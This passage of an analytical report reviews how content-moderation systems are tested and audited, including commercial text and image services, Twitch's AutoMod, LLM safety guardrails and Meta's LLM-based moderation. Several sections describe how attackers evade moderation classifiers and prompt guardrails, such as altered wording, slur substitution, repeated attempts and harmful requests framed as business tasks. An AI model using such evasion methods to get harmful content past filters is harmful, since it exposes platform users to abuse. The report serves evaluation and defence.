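Testers can then count a group as correct only if all four verdicts are right. Random guessing would get one group in 16 right, and a system that adds a picture score to a caption score would never get one right, as the proof about such systems shows. A model could still succeed by passing every odd combination, because harmless combinations can also be odd, such as a compliment about smell under a picture of an empty desert. Some of the harmless combinations should therefore make sense.

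People also have to judge the whole post, and they should be people who did not make it and do not know its intended meaning. If most of them see no harm, the software's "harmless" rating should not count as a miss.

Finally, the test needs a large random sample of ordinary posts, because the matched combinations are unusually difficult and would probably make the false positive rate look too high. Recall and the false positive rate should be reported separately, since a system that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

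### What a test without a miss proves

Suppose a system catches all 300 harmful posts in a test. If its true miss rate is *m*, the probability of this result is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *m* is 1%. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. When a system catches every case in a test of a different size, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

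By the same rule, testers need about 3,000 ordinary posts without a single wrong flag to show that a false positive rate is below 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the testers drew the cases at random and independently from the posts they want to make a claim about. Cases made from the same template are not independent. Bhaskar and colleagues' test set has an average of 180 memes for each function, made up of ten versions each of 18 memes. For a model that got all 180 right, the limit would be about 1.7% if the cases were independent, but about 15% if the ten versions of each meme always succeeded or failed together. The true limit would be somewhere in between.

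### Opponents who can try again

Someone trying to evade moderation chooses posts deliberately and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. So even if the test of 300 posts had correctly shown a miss rate just below 1%, someone with 300 attempts would probably get at least one post through.

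Real attempts are not independent. Small variations on a post that the system recognises will mostly fail together, while a person who learns from each failure will do better than chance. The best-case figures in published tests reflect this kind of selection, and the two given here are each the highest among several combinations of system and content. *MTTM* (2023) used eleven rules to alter toxic messages automatically and reported error rates of up to 83.9% for Google's text moderation. Wang (2023), in *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion*, spread toxic content over several media and reported error rates of up to 100% for commercial systems.

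The number of attempts also has practical limits. Lal and colleagues assumed that the attacker could query the classifier as often as they liked. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent comments, including some from DynaHate, to the streaming site Twitch. They could send only 0.43 messages a second, at which rate their main set of 107,000 comments would take almost three days. Twitch also repeatedly banned their test accounts, and they eventually created 30 developer accounts.

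An ordinary user would find evading moderation much harder than a research team did. But anyone can download an open classifier such as Llama Guard and test it without limit on their own computer. A result is much easier to interpret if the testers state how many attempts each success took and what the system revealed after each attempt.

### Public test sets that leak into training

Once a test is public, its cases can end up in a model's training data, and the model may memorize the answers. A newer benchmark may also reuse cases from older ones. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) mentions that HateModerate (2024) includes cases from HateCheck and DynaHate.

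*GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme example from software that screens prompts for chatbots. One detector had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 unfamiliar prompts because it caught none of the harmful ones. But the two sets may contain different kinds of prompts, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

Young (2025) tested ten such detectors in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* and found the same pattern. The most accurate one, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly judged 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The small sample cannot explain this gap, because its margin of error is only about eight percentage points.

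Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data, but the two sets differ in other ways. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, which makes them harder to recognise. Only ten of the 145 new prompts were harmless, compared with more than a third of the public ones. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore score over 33% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, without having memorised any of them.

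The cleanest way to detect leakage is to write new cases by the same method as the old ones and compare the scores. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) does something similar by rebuilding the HateBench test with text from newer language models. But a change in scores could also come from the newer models' different writing style.

### Disputed labels and unreadable alterations

A model's score can be no more reliable than the test's labels. Goldzycher and colleagues found that annotators' early disagreements often came down to three questions: whether migrants from countries such as France are a protected group, whether quoting hate speech is hateful if the writer's own view is unclear, and whether a vague call for violence targets anyone in particular. The team settled the first and third by rule. For the second, it asked annotators to hint at the writer's view. This made the labels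 more consistent, but real posts often contain no such hint.

Ng and colleagues' requirement that three annotators agree has a similar effect. It removes labelling mistakes but also borderline cases, where software is probably most likely to fail. A high score on the remaining cases is therefore weak evidence of how well the software handles posts that human moderators disagree about.

Keeping disputed cases causes the opposite problem. In Vidgen and colleagues' project, agreement between annotators fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last classifier had a macro-F1 of 92 on test entries from the first round and 76 on those from the fourth. The later entries were harder, but some of the additional errors may be on entries whose labels people would also dispute.

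Tests with altered content also need to check that people can still understand it, because an alteration can get past software just by making a message unreadable. Qu and colleagues left unreadable illusions out of their test for this reason. Suppose a classifier misses 60 of 100 altered posts, and readers who have not seen the originals cannot understand 25 of those 60. Only the other 35 are successful evasions. If readers can understand 70 of the 100 altered posts, the relevant miss rate is 35 out of 70, or 50%, instead of 60%.

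## Audits of commercial moderation services

A website that doesn't build its own moderation software can send each comment or picture to a commercial service from a company such as OpenAI, Google or Amazon, which returns scores for categories such as insults or violence. An auditor sends the service material that people have already labelled and counts the errors. Unlike a laboratory test of a research model, an audit measures the product that customers use, including any filters the company has built around its model.

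Such an audit is a black-box test, in which the auditor sees only the inputs and outputs. The auditor usually can't tell which training data caused an error, or whether the company changed the model during the test. Customers also choose their own thresholds and may have people review flagged posts, so an audit at one threshold doesn't show how many harmful posts stay up on a particular website.

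### Five services for text

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit so far. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

They used four datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments, which has longer comments, and HateXplain, which has short posts, contain mostly explicit abuse. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or open insults. Much of ToxiGen is machine-written. Each cell in the table gives the share of hateful texts the service missed, then the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged.

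| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | about 54% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33%, which is inconsistent with the 70% accuracy in the same row. The table uses the miss rate that the accuracy implies.

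All five services missed more hateful texts in the two implicit datasets than in either explicit one. Google missed the fewest in all four, but only because it flagged so many texts, including more than half of the harmless ones in Civil Comments. Amazon's results on that dataset look much better, but if only 0.1% of a website's comments were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 80 of its flags would be correct.

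Some of these errors come from the choice of threshold. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but its AUROC was 0.83, meaning it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones. A customer could catch many more of the hateful texts by lowering the threshold. Changing the threshold would not fix Google's results on HateXplain, where its AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing.

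Perspective's measured performance also depended heavily on the test data. Jigsaw reports AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 from its own tests. The audit found 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

For each target group, the team calculated an AUROC on a mixture of texts, half about that group and half from the whole dataset. These are the results on ToxiGen:

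| Target group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Black people | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Disabled people | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Jewish people | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Latino people | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
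| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Muslims | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people. 200 of the 400 were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that hate against disabled people often goes undetected. That may be true of most services, but OpenAI scored better on this group than on any other in ToxiGen, and Amazon did the same in Civil Comments. Which groups a service handles badly seems to depend heavily on the service and the dataset. Some groups are also small, with only 202 texts about women in ToxiGen, so differences of a few points mean little.

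### How the names of groups affect the scores

To test whether a service reacts to the name of a group, the team changed only that name, for example from "Muslim" to "Christian" or from "gay" to "straight", and compared the scores. They did this with 34 terms, in 25,738 pairs of simple template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Comparing error rates between groups can't prove such a reaction, because the texts about one group may be harder to classify than those about another.

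Across the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than its replacement, one of the largest effects. The effect was small for words about women and Black people, and words for Latino people mostly scored lower than the corresponding words for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

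The second method estimates how much each word contributes to a score. A program hides different combinations of words, sends each version to the service and averages the changes in the score. This takes so many queries that the team applied it only to texts the services had misclassified, and the requests to Perspective and Microsoft's service still ran continuously for two weeks. Words such as "gay", "Muslim" and, for Perspective, "black" contributed most to wrong flags. Of the 50 sets of similar words that contributed most to Google's wrong flags, 26 were names for groups of people.

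A classifier can learn from its training data to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with one of the 34 terms are labeled "hateful", so a model trained on such data can do well this way. It will then flag neutral sentences about the group. It will also flag counter-speech, which opposes hate but often repeats the hateful words, and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed.

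The same tendency makes coded hate hard to detect, because a writer can refer to a group indirectly and avoid every word the model associates with hate. Friendly words can lower the score further, and "lucky" and "health" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's misses. This resembles compositional harm within a single sentence.

Two of the researchers also read 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses to find the causes. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses, and unfamiliar descriptions of the target group for another 8% to 15%. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15% to 27% of the wrong flags for four services but 6% for Perspective. For 19% to 30% of the misses, the researchers saw no hate in the text or were unsure, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

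Unusual spelling explained at most 3% of the misses. This is weak evidence about deliberate disguise, because the team didn't alter any texts to evade the services.

Splitting a long text can also prevent a moderation service from detecting harm that depends on sentences in different pieces, because the service never receives those sentences together. OpenAI advised customers to split long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters for higher accuracy, but Hartmann and colleagues found no guidance on what to do if the service flags only some pieces.

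### Twitch's filter for live chat

Twitch lets streamers filter their live chat with a tool called AutoMod. Shukla and colleagues chose to audit it after considering 43 large platforms for one with adjustable filters where nobody outside the team would see the hateful messages. They set up a closed channel with three chatbots. One sent messages, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and the third received AutoMod's reports of the messages it had held back.

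In December 2024 and January 2025, the team sent about 300,000 messages, including repeats and follow-up tests. The messages came mainly from four datasets: SBIC, ToxiGen, DynaHate and the Implicit Hate Corpus. The table shows the main results with the discrimination filters at their strictest setting.

| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
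| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

The 41% for DynaHate is the highest catch rate in the table, but it is no better than chance, because AutoMod flagged the same share of harmless messages. People wrote DynaHate to fool a classifier, so it is unusually hard. SBIC consists of real posts, and AutoMod still missed 81% of those that every annotator had found offensive.

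AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect offensive messages. The team took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained slurs, and replaced the name of the group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110. It also blocked many harmless messages, although Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when someone clearly means them in an empowering way. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in educational or supportive messages. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because the messages were built around phrases likely to trigger the filter, these rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary educational messages.

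Senders could get much more past AutoMod by altering their wording. When researchers made small changes to 50 sensitive phrases that it had caught every time, the most effective kinds of change cut the catch rate to 4%. AutoMod still recognised some very common slurs after almost every change.

The researchers also tested whether AutoMod uses the rest of the conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless ones. They conclude that AutoMod ignores earlier messages, which is plausible, but the test is weak. The harmless messages had nothing to do with the hateful ones, so even a system that reads whole conversations would probably have made the same decisions. A better test would use replies that are harmful only after a particular message, such as "Go for it" under a post about suicide.

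For comparison, the team gave seven open language models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to judge messages. The models caught 72% to 86% of the hateful ones, while AutoMod caught 24% on the same task. Their F1 scores were 69 to 79. If half the messages were hateful, flagging everything would score 67, so the models must also have wrongly flagged many harmless messages. Live chat also needs almost instant decisions, which favours a simpler filter, though one of the seven models has only about two billion parameters.

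### Harmful pictures from image generators

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined whether moderation software recognises harmful AI-generated pictures. People rated 1,500 of the pictures produced by five open image generators, with at least four ratings per picture. The researchers then tested OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's open model ShieldGemma. In this table, the first figure is the share of harmful pictures that the system caught and the second is its precision.

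| Kind of harm | OpenAI | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 69% / 93% | 63% / 94% | 37% / 59% |
| Sexual content | 30% / 98% | 71% / 65% | 20% / 10% |
| Self-harm | 15% / 93% | 65% / 18% | 59% / 9% |
| Hate speech | 4% / 4% | 7% / 100% | 56% / 22% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 8% / 5% | 0% / 0% | 32% / 10% |

OpenAI's low catch rate for self-harm is mostly due to the threshold, which the auditors set at 0.5 for every system. Its AUROC for self-harm was 0.95, so it ranked the pictures well and would have caught many more at a lower threshold. The same is true for sexual content, where its AUROC was 0.92.

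OpenAI's AUROC was 0.49 for hate speech and 0.47 for stereotypes, no better than guessing. But neither OpenAI's service nor ShieldGemma has a category for these harms in images, so the team used the highest score in any category. The results therefore don't show that a hate detector failed, though customers may wrongly assume that an image service covers hate. They are consistent with the earlier test with hidden messages, in which OpenAI's service flagged only 3% of hate symbols shown plainly.

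The labels for hate and stereotypes are also less certain, because the eight raters agreed less about them than about sex, violence and self-harm, and all eight had a Greek cultural background. The team counted mildly harmful pictures as harmful, which probably lowered the catch rates.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the services did poorly partly because they were trained mostly on real photographs. That could be right, but the study didn't include real harmful photographs for comparison. The team also didn't alter the finished pictures to fool the services, so the content the services missed was undisguised. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), which tested simple alterations on image services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, concludes that customers shouldn't rely on such services as their only protection.

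### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API, a free service that newspapers such as the *New York Times* used to moderate comments, will stop working after 31 December 2026. In 2021 it processed 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another service.

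Researchers used Perspective as a standard measure of toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), by a second team that includes Hartmann, surveys 241 papers that used or studied it and argues that the field relied too much on a private tool it didn't control. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it, so the same text could get different scores in different years. Researchers could measure its biases but not explain them, because Jigsaw hadn't documented who labelled the training data or what instructions the labellers received. For example, *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages.

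The paper's most serious criticism is that developers used Perspective to check models that Perspective had helped to create. Suppose Perspective wrongly gives high scores to harmless sentences in African American English. A company that removes high-scoring text from its training data will remove many of these sentences, and the resulting model will write fewer like them. If the company then uses Perspective to grade the model's answers, the model will get a good toxicity score, and the company won't be able to detect the original mistake from that score.

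This account of how errors can persist is persuasive, but the team didn't measure how much those errors affected any particular language model. The team also acknowledges that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published more about its system than competitors did about theirs.

To preserve a record, the team released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare old results with new classifiers, but they can't use them to find out how Perspective would have scored a new or altered text. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat evasion tests on it, including the HateCheck test and the automated search for new kinds of toxicity.

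*Bye Bye Perspective API* warns that researchers could become just as dependent on OpenAI's free moderation service, where the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" may change. This risk remains even though OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* also lists a dated version that researchers can name in their papers, because the company could withdraw that version. The paper recommends open models with clear version numbers for new projects and, in the longer term, a shared tool with several funders, so that it doesn't depend on one company.

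### What has changed since the audits

Companies have replaced or are retiring three of the five text services from the 2024 audit: Perspective, OpenAI's service and Microsoft's. OpenAI shut down its older text moderation models on 27 October 2025 and recommends omni-moderation instead, according to its *Deprecations*. Microsoft marked Azure Content Moderator for replacement in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it in March 2027. The new service, Azure AI Content Safety, handles more languages and drops the older service's built-in list of forbidden terms, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*.

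The other two services are still available. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* does not list toxicity detection among the several features closed to new customers. Google has added a second text moderation model, but the first is still the default, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language V2 API*. The audit's results are therefore more likely to apply to these two services, although either company may have updated its model without changing the name.

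OpenAI has tried to reduce its model's reliance on the names of groups. It generated training sentences from templates, filling the same blank either with a group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 generated examples raised an earlier version's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551 on a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds. Such pairs can teach a model that "black" is often just a colour, but it is less clear that they teach it to pass a neutral sentence about Black people.

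Some findings have held up in repeated tests. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their error-rate and word-swap tests in the summer of 2024 and got consistent results. They also found that Perspective still had trouble with counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, as HateCheck had reported in 2021. The Twitch audit found similar weaknesses in a separate product, using some of the same datasets.

OpenAI's newer service, omni-moderation, has done poorly in several image tests, including the one with sets of harmless pictures, but those tests didn't measure whether it still reacts to the names of groups in text. No one seems to have published a repeat of the word-swap test on omni-moderation or Azure AI Content Safety. At the 25 queries a second that OpenAI allowed in 2024, scoring both versions of all 25,738 template pairs would take about 35 minutes.

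## What platforms' figures and reported cases show

Outside auditors have to supply their own test posts, but platforms can sample what users actually post and see, and Meta publishes several figures based on such samples. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the precision of Meta's removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026, so about 8% to 9% of removals were mistakes.

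Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so this could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. None of these figures measures the share of harmful posts that Meta caught.

### How Meta measures its own moderation

Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of the content it took action on, so the sample excludes harmful posts that Meta never found. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements.

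The overall figure can also hide poor precision under a single policy. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million items of spam with 92% precision and 8 million items of incitement with 50% precision. Overall precision would still be about 91%, although half of the incitement removals would be wrong.

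A second measure, the proactive rate, is the share of content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, reported that the rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%. Rosen, then Meta's vice-president of integrity, was answering press reports based on leaked documents, and conceded that the rate doesn't measure what the company misses.

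The proactive rate can rise without any improvement in the software. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) gives the example of spammers who post the same malicious link 10 million times. If Meta spots the link before anyone reports it, the rate goes up until the attack ends. The rate can also fall when moderation gets better. If Meta removes 957 posts, 30 of them after user reports, the rate is 96.9%. If it then removes another 84 harmful posts that users reported, the rate drops to 89.0%.

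Prevalence is the only one of the three measures that can include harmful posts Meta missed, because it comes from a sample of all views. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) states that the people who label the sample review the whole post, even if the sampled view showed only part of it. This gives them a fair chance of recognising pictures that are harmful only in combination. The sample leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, where a small group would be likely to use its own code. For very rare violations, Meta finds too few examples to estimate prevalence and publishes only an upper limit.

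### How 91% precision can hide most compositional harm

Suppose people publish 1,000 harmful posts, of which 100 are compositional. The system catches 855 of the other 900, or 95%. It catches only 16 of the 100 compositional ones, the same share as OpenAI's moderation service caught of the harmful picture sets in the test described earlier. It also wrongly removes 86 harmless posts. Of the 957 posts it removes, 871 are harmful, so its precision is 91.0%, about the same as Facebook's.

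The middle row of this table is that system. The other rows change only the number of compositional posts it catches.

| Compositional posts caught, of 100 | Precision | Recall | Harmful posts left up | Of those, not compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 85.5% | 145 | 45 |
| 16 | 91.0% | 87.1% | 129 | 45 |
| 90 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 55 | 45 |

Precision differs by less than one percentage point between a system that catches no compositional harm and one that catches nearly all of it, and Meta's margin of error could easily be larger than that difference. The same is true if the 100 posts are disguised ones instead.

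Prevalence is a better measure if the labellers recognise what the software missed. If all posts get the same number of views, the prevalence of harmful posts falls by more than half from the middle row to the bottom one. But labellers who don't recognise compositional harm would count 45 posts in every row and report no change.

### How labellers affect prevalence

There is a standard correction for labellers' mistakes, which Dobi and colleagues describe in their account of Pinterest's measurements. If a labeller has a recall of *r* and a false positive rate of *f*, then

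true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If 0.1% of views go to harmful posts, and the labeller recognises 80% of those and wrongly labels 0.01% of the rest as harmful, measured prevalence will be about 0.09%. The formula corrects this to 0.1%.

However, the formula needs an accurate value of *r*, which Pinterest estimates by comparing the labelling model's decisions with those of experts on a set of test posts. If that set contains few disguised posts, the estimated *r* will be too high for them and the corrected figure will still be too low. Pinterest prefers to report the uncorrected figure internally and watch whether *r* and *f* change. It also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports, so counting reports is a poor substitute for measuring prevalence.

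Meta's figures show how much labelling can affect measured prevalence. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. If the new labels are right and the real amount of nudity stayed the same, reviewers had previously missed about a third of it. Nudity is much easier to recognise than a threat conveyed by the order of four ordinary pictures.

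In the same March announcement, Meta also said that AI would help to measure prevalence in later reports. In the next report, nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to large language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. Meta is probably at least partly right, because a change in labelling could have affected several areas, and prevalence stayed about the same in most others. But Meta was changing its enforcement and its measurement in the same period. If similar models do both jobs, a post that evades enforcement may also be counted as harmless when prevalence is measured. Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules.

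Prevalence also depends on what the rules forbid. After Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, with prevalence largely unchanged for most kinds of violation. SMEX, a digital-rights group, calls this misleading because Meta now measures prevalence under the looser rules. Posts that Meta used to ban and now allows no longer count as violations.

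### Meta's case for newer AI systems

Meta's figures now also cover a very different system. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that large language models had replaced people on about half of review requests by June 2026. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Both numbers come from the *Financial Times*.

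Meta (2026) published its first test results for the new systems in March:

- They found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day, aimed at people's login details, that no review team had caught.
- They caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They helped to cut user reports about impostors of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%.
- They covered the languages of 98% of people online, where the older systems covered around 80 languages.

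These are large improvements, but Meta doesn't give recall for any of them. Catching twice as much solicitation as the review teams did could mean catching most of it or only a small part, depending on how much the teams missed. Reports about impostors fell, which is encouraging, but people only report the impostors they recognise.

Two of Meta's examples involve harmless parts. In one, somebody logged into an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. A human reviewer might have found each change harmless, but the AI detected that someone was taking over the account. In the other, it identified a fake sporting goods shop from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address, though the address alone might have been enough. The new systems can therefore connect such clues, which many models in the experiments failed to do. However, Meta chose both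 examples itself, so they are very little evidence of how often the systems fail.

Meta's broadest claim is that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, on average. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a November statement that attributes these figures to the company's latest tests. The figures were the same in June, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

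An average like this can hide a decline in one area. Suppose human reviewers find 700 of the 900 ordinary violations in the earlier example and 50 of the 100 compositional ones, for a total of 750. A model that finds 810 ordinary violations and 15 compositional ones finds 825 in total, which is 10% more, even though it misses far more of the compositional ones. Nothing suggests that this happened at Meta, but the published figures don't rule it out.

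The training data is another reason for caution. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its models partly on past human decisions on appeals. Most appeals come from users whose posts Meta removed, so a model can learn a lot from those decisions about wrongful removals and much less about posts Meta should have removed.

### Reported failures

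In October 2026, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta in the country's electoral court of restricting his campaign's reach. The court told the company to treat the two candidates alike or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day it did not. Meta denied any unequal treatment and blamed technical errors, but the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than his opponent's. Lula won the election on 25 October, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

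Meta also suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action on 17 October. A spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later he wrote that Meta's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. A Senate candidate in Florida faced restrictions in the same weeks, and Meta again blamed its systems.

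Wallace presents these cases as a result of Meta's growing automation. That seems fair for automation in general, but the cases are weak evidence about the new language models. Both explanations for the No Kings suspension concern the account's activity, so a model may never have assessed the posts' content. One of the Lula campaign's complaints was that automatic translation had turned "future prisoner" into "future president" in comments about his opponent. Meta's older systems also made similar mistakes. A bug in late 2025, before the March rollout, briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

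Staff accounts are more direct evidence about the new models. On 25 November, the *Guardian* reported warnings from Meta employees that the AI systems have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that they shouldn't. Dupré's summary adds that some teams have only two-thirds or half of their former staff, and that users find it harder to get a mistake corrected. These employees have inside knowledge of the systems, but they are anonymous, some may fear for their jobs, and the reports give no error rates. Meta's tests and the staff's complaints could both be accurate if the models are better on average but worse in some languages.

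*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many a month. Part of the rise may be because more people had heard of the group, and some of the takedowns may have been justified.

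Nearly all of these reports concern over-moderation. People notice at once when their accounts disappear, and campaigns and newspapers take up their cases, while harmful posts that stay up get less attention. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that cuts to Meta's safety teams will lead to more missed hate and incitement in the region, but it bases this on past failures and has no new measurements.

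The best evidence of under-moderation comes from disputes. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions under EU law. According to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*, the centre overturned 70% of the decisions to leave up reported hate speech that it reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026. The share was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. People probably take only their strongest cases to the centre, so these figures don't measure how often platforms miss hate speech. But users had already reported every one of these posts, so the platforms failed to judge them correctly rather than to detect them. Dupré also mentions AI-generated videos of child abuse that Meta left up after users reported them.

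### Algospeak and other evasion in use

Fear of wrongful removal is one reason people use algospeak, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" and "seggs" for "sex". Many of these users are writing about their own depression, a bereavement, sexual health or the news, and they worry that a filter will delete the post, show it to fewer people or cut their advertising income. Platforms rarely publish which words have these effects, so users guess, and some avoid words that are allowed. The audits of commercial services suggest that their fear is reasonable, because several services wrongly flagged harmless posts for mentioning a sensitive subject.

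A coded word or emoji is therefore poor evidence of harm. If 20 of every 1,000 posts with a certain emoji offer drugs, a filter that flags the emoji has a precision of 2%. To identify sellers, a model has to read the rest of the post and sometimes the poster's profile.

In 2021 NBC News reported that anti-vaccine groups on Facebook had renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party" and were using code words to match, after Facebook began to crack down on false claims about vaccines.

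Meta expects its newer systems to adapt to changing slang, emoji and regional code words, including those used to sell drugs. This is plausible, but the company has published no test of it.

Monitoring groups also have trouble measuring coded content, because one common method is to count known words. APC cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that derogatory terms for gay men and transgender people became 58% and 62% more common on X after Elon Musk bought it. Such a count misses users who switched to terms that aren't on the list. If a platform blocked the listed words, the count would fall even if users expressed the same hatred in code.

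Reports of split-up content are rarer still. The real videos in the *Distributed Implicit Harm* experiment are among the clearest examples. Meta describes a looser case, an Iranian influence network that it removed in late 2025 before the network had built a real audience. One set of accounts posed as "creators", such as political scientists, and another set spread what they wrote. A single post could pass for somebody's opinion, and the deception lay largely in who was behind the accounts and how they worked together.

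CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a comment to the board that reviews Meta's decisions, lists interpreting context and moderating across different parts of a platform as persistent problems. Both matter when someone spreads content across a post, its comments and a profile. All these cases come from people who spotted the evasion, so we can't tell from them how common it is.

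### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to publish error rates and indicators of accuracy for their automated moderation, broken down by official EU language. Since the second half of 2025, they have also had to use a common template. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), this will make platforms easier to compare.

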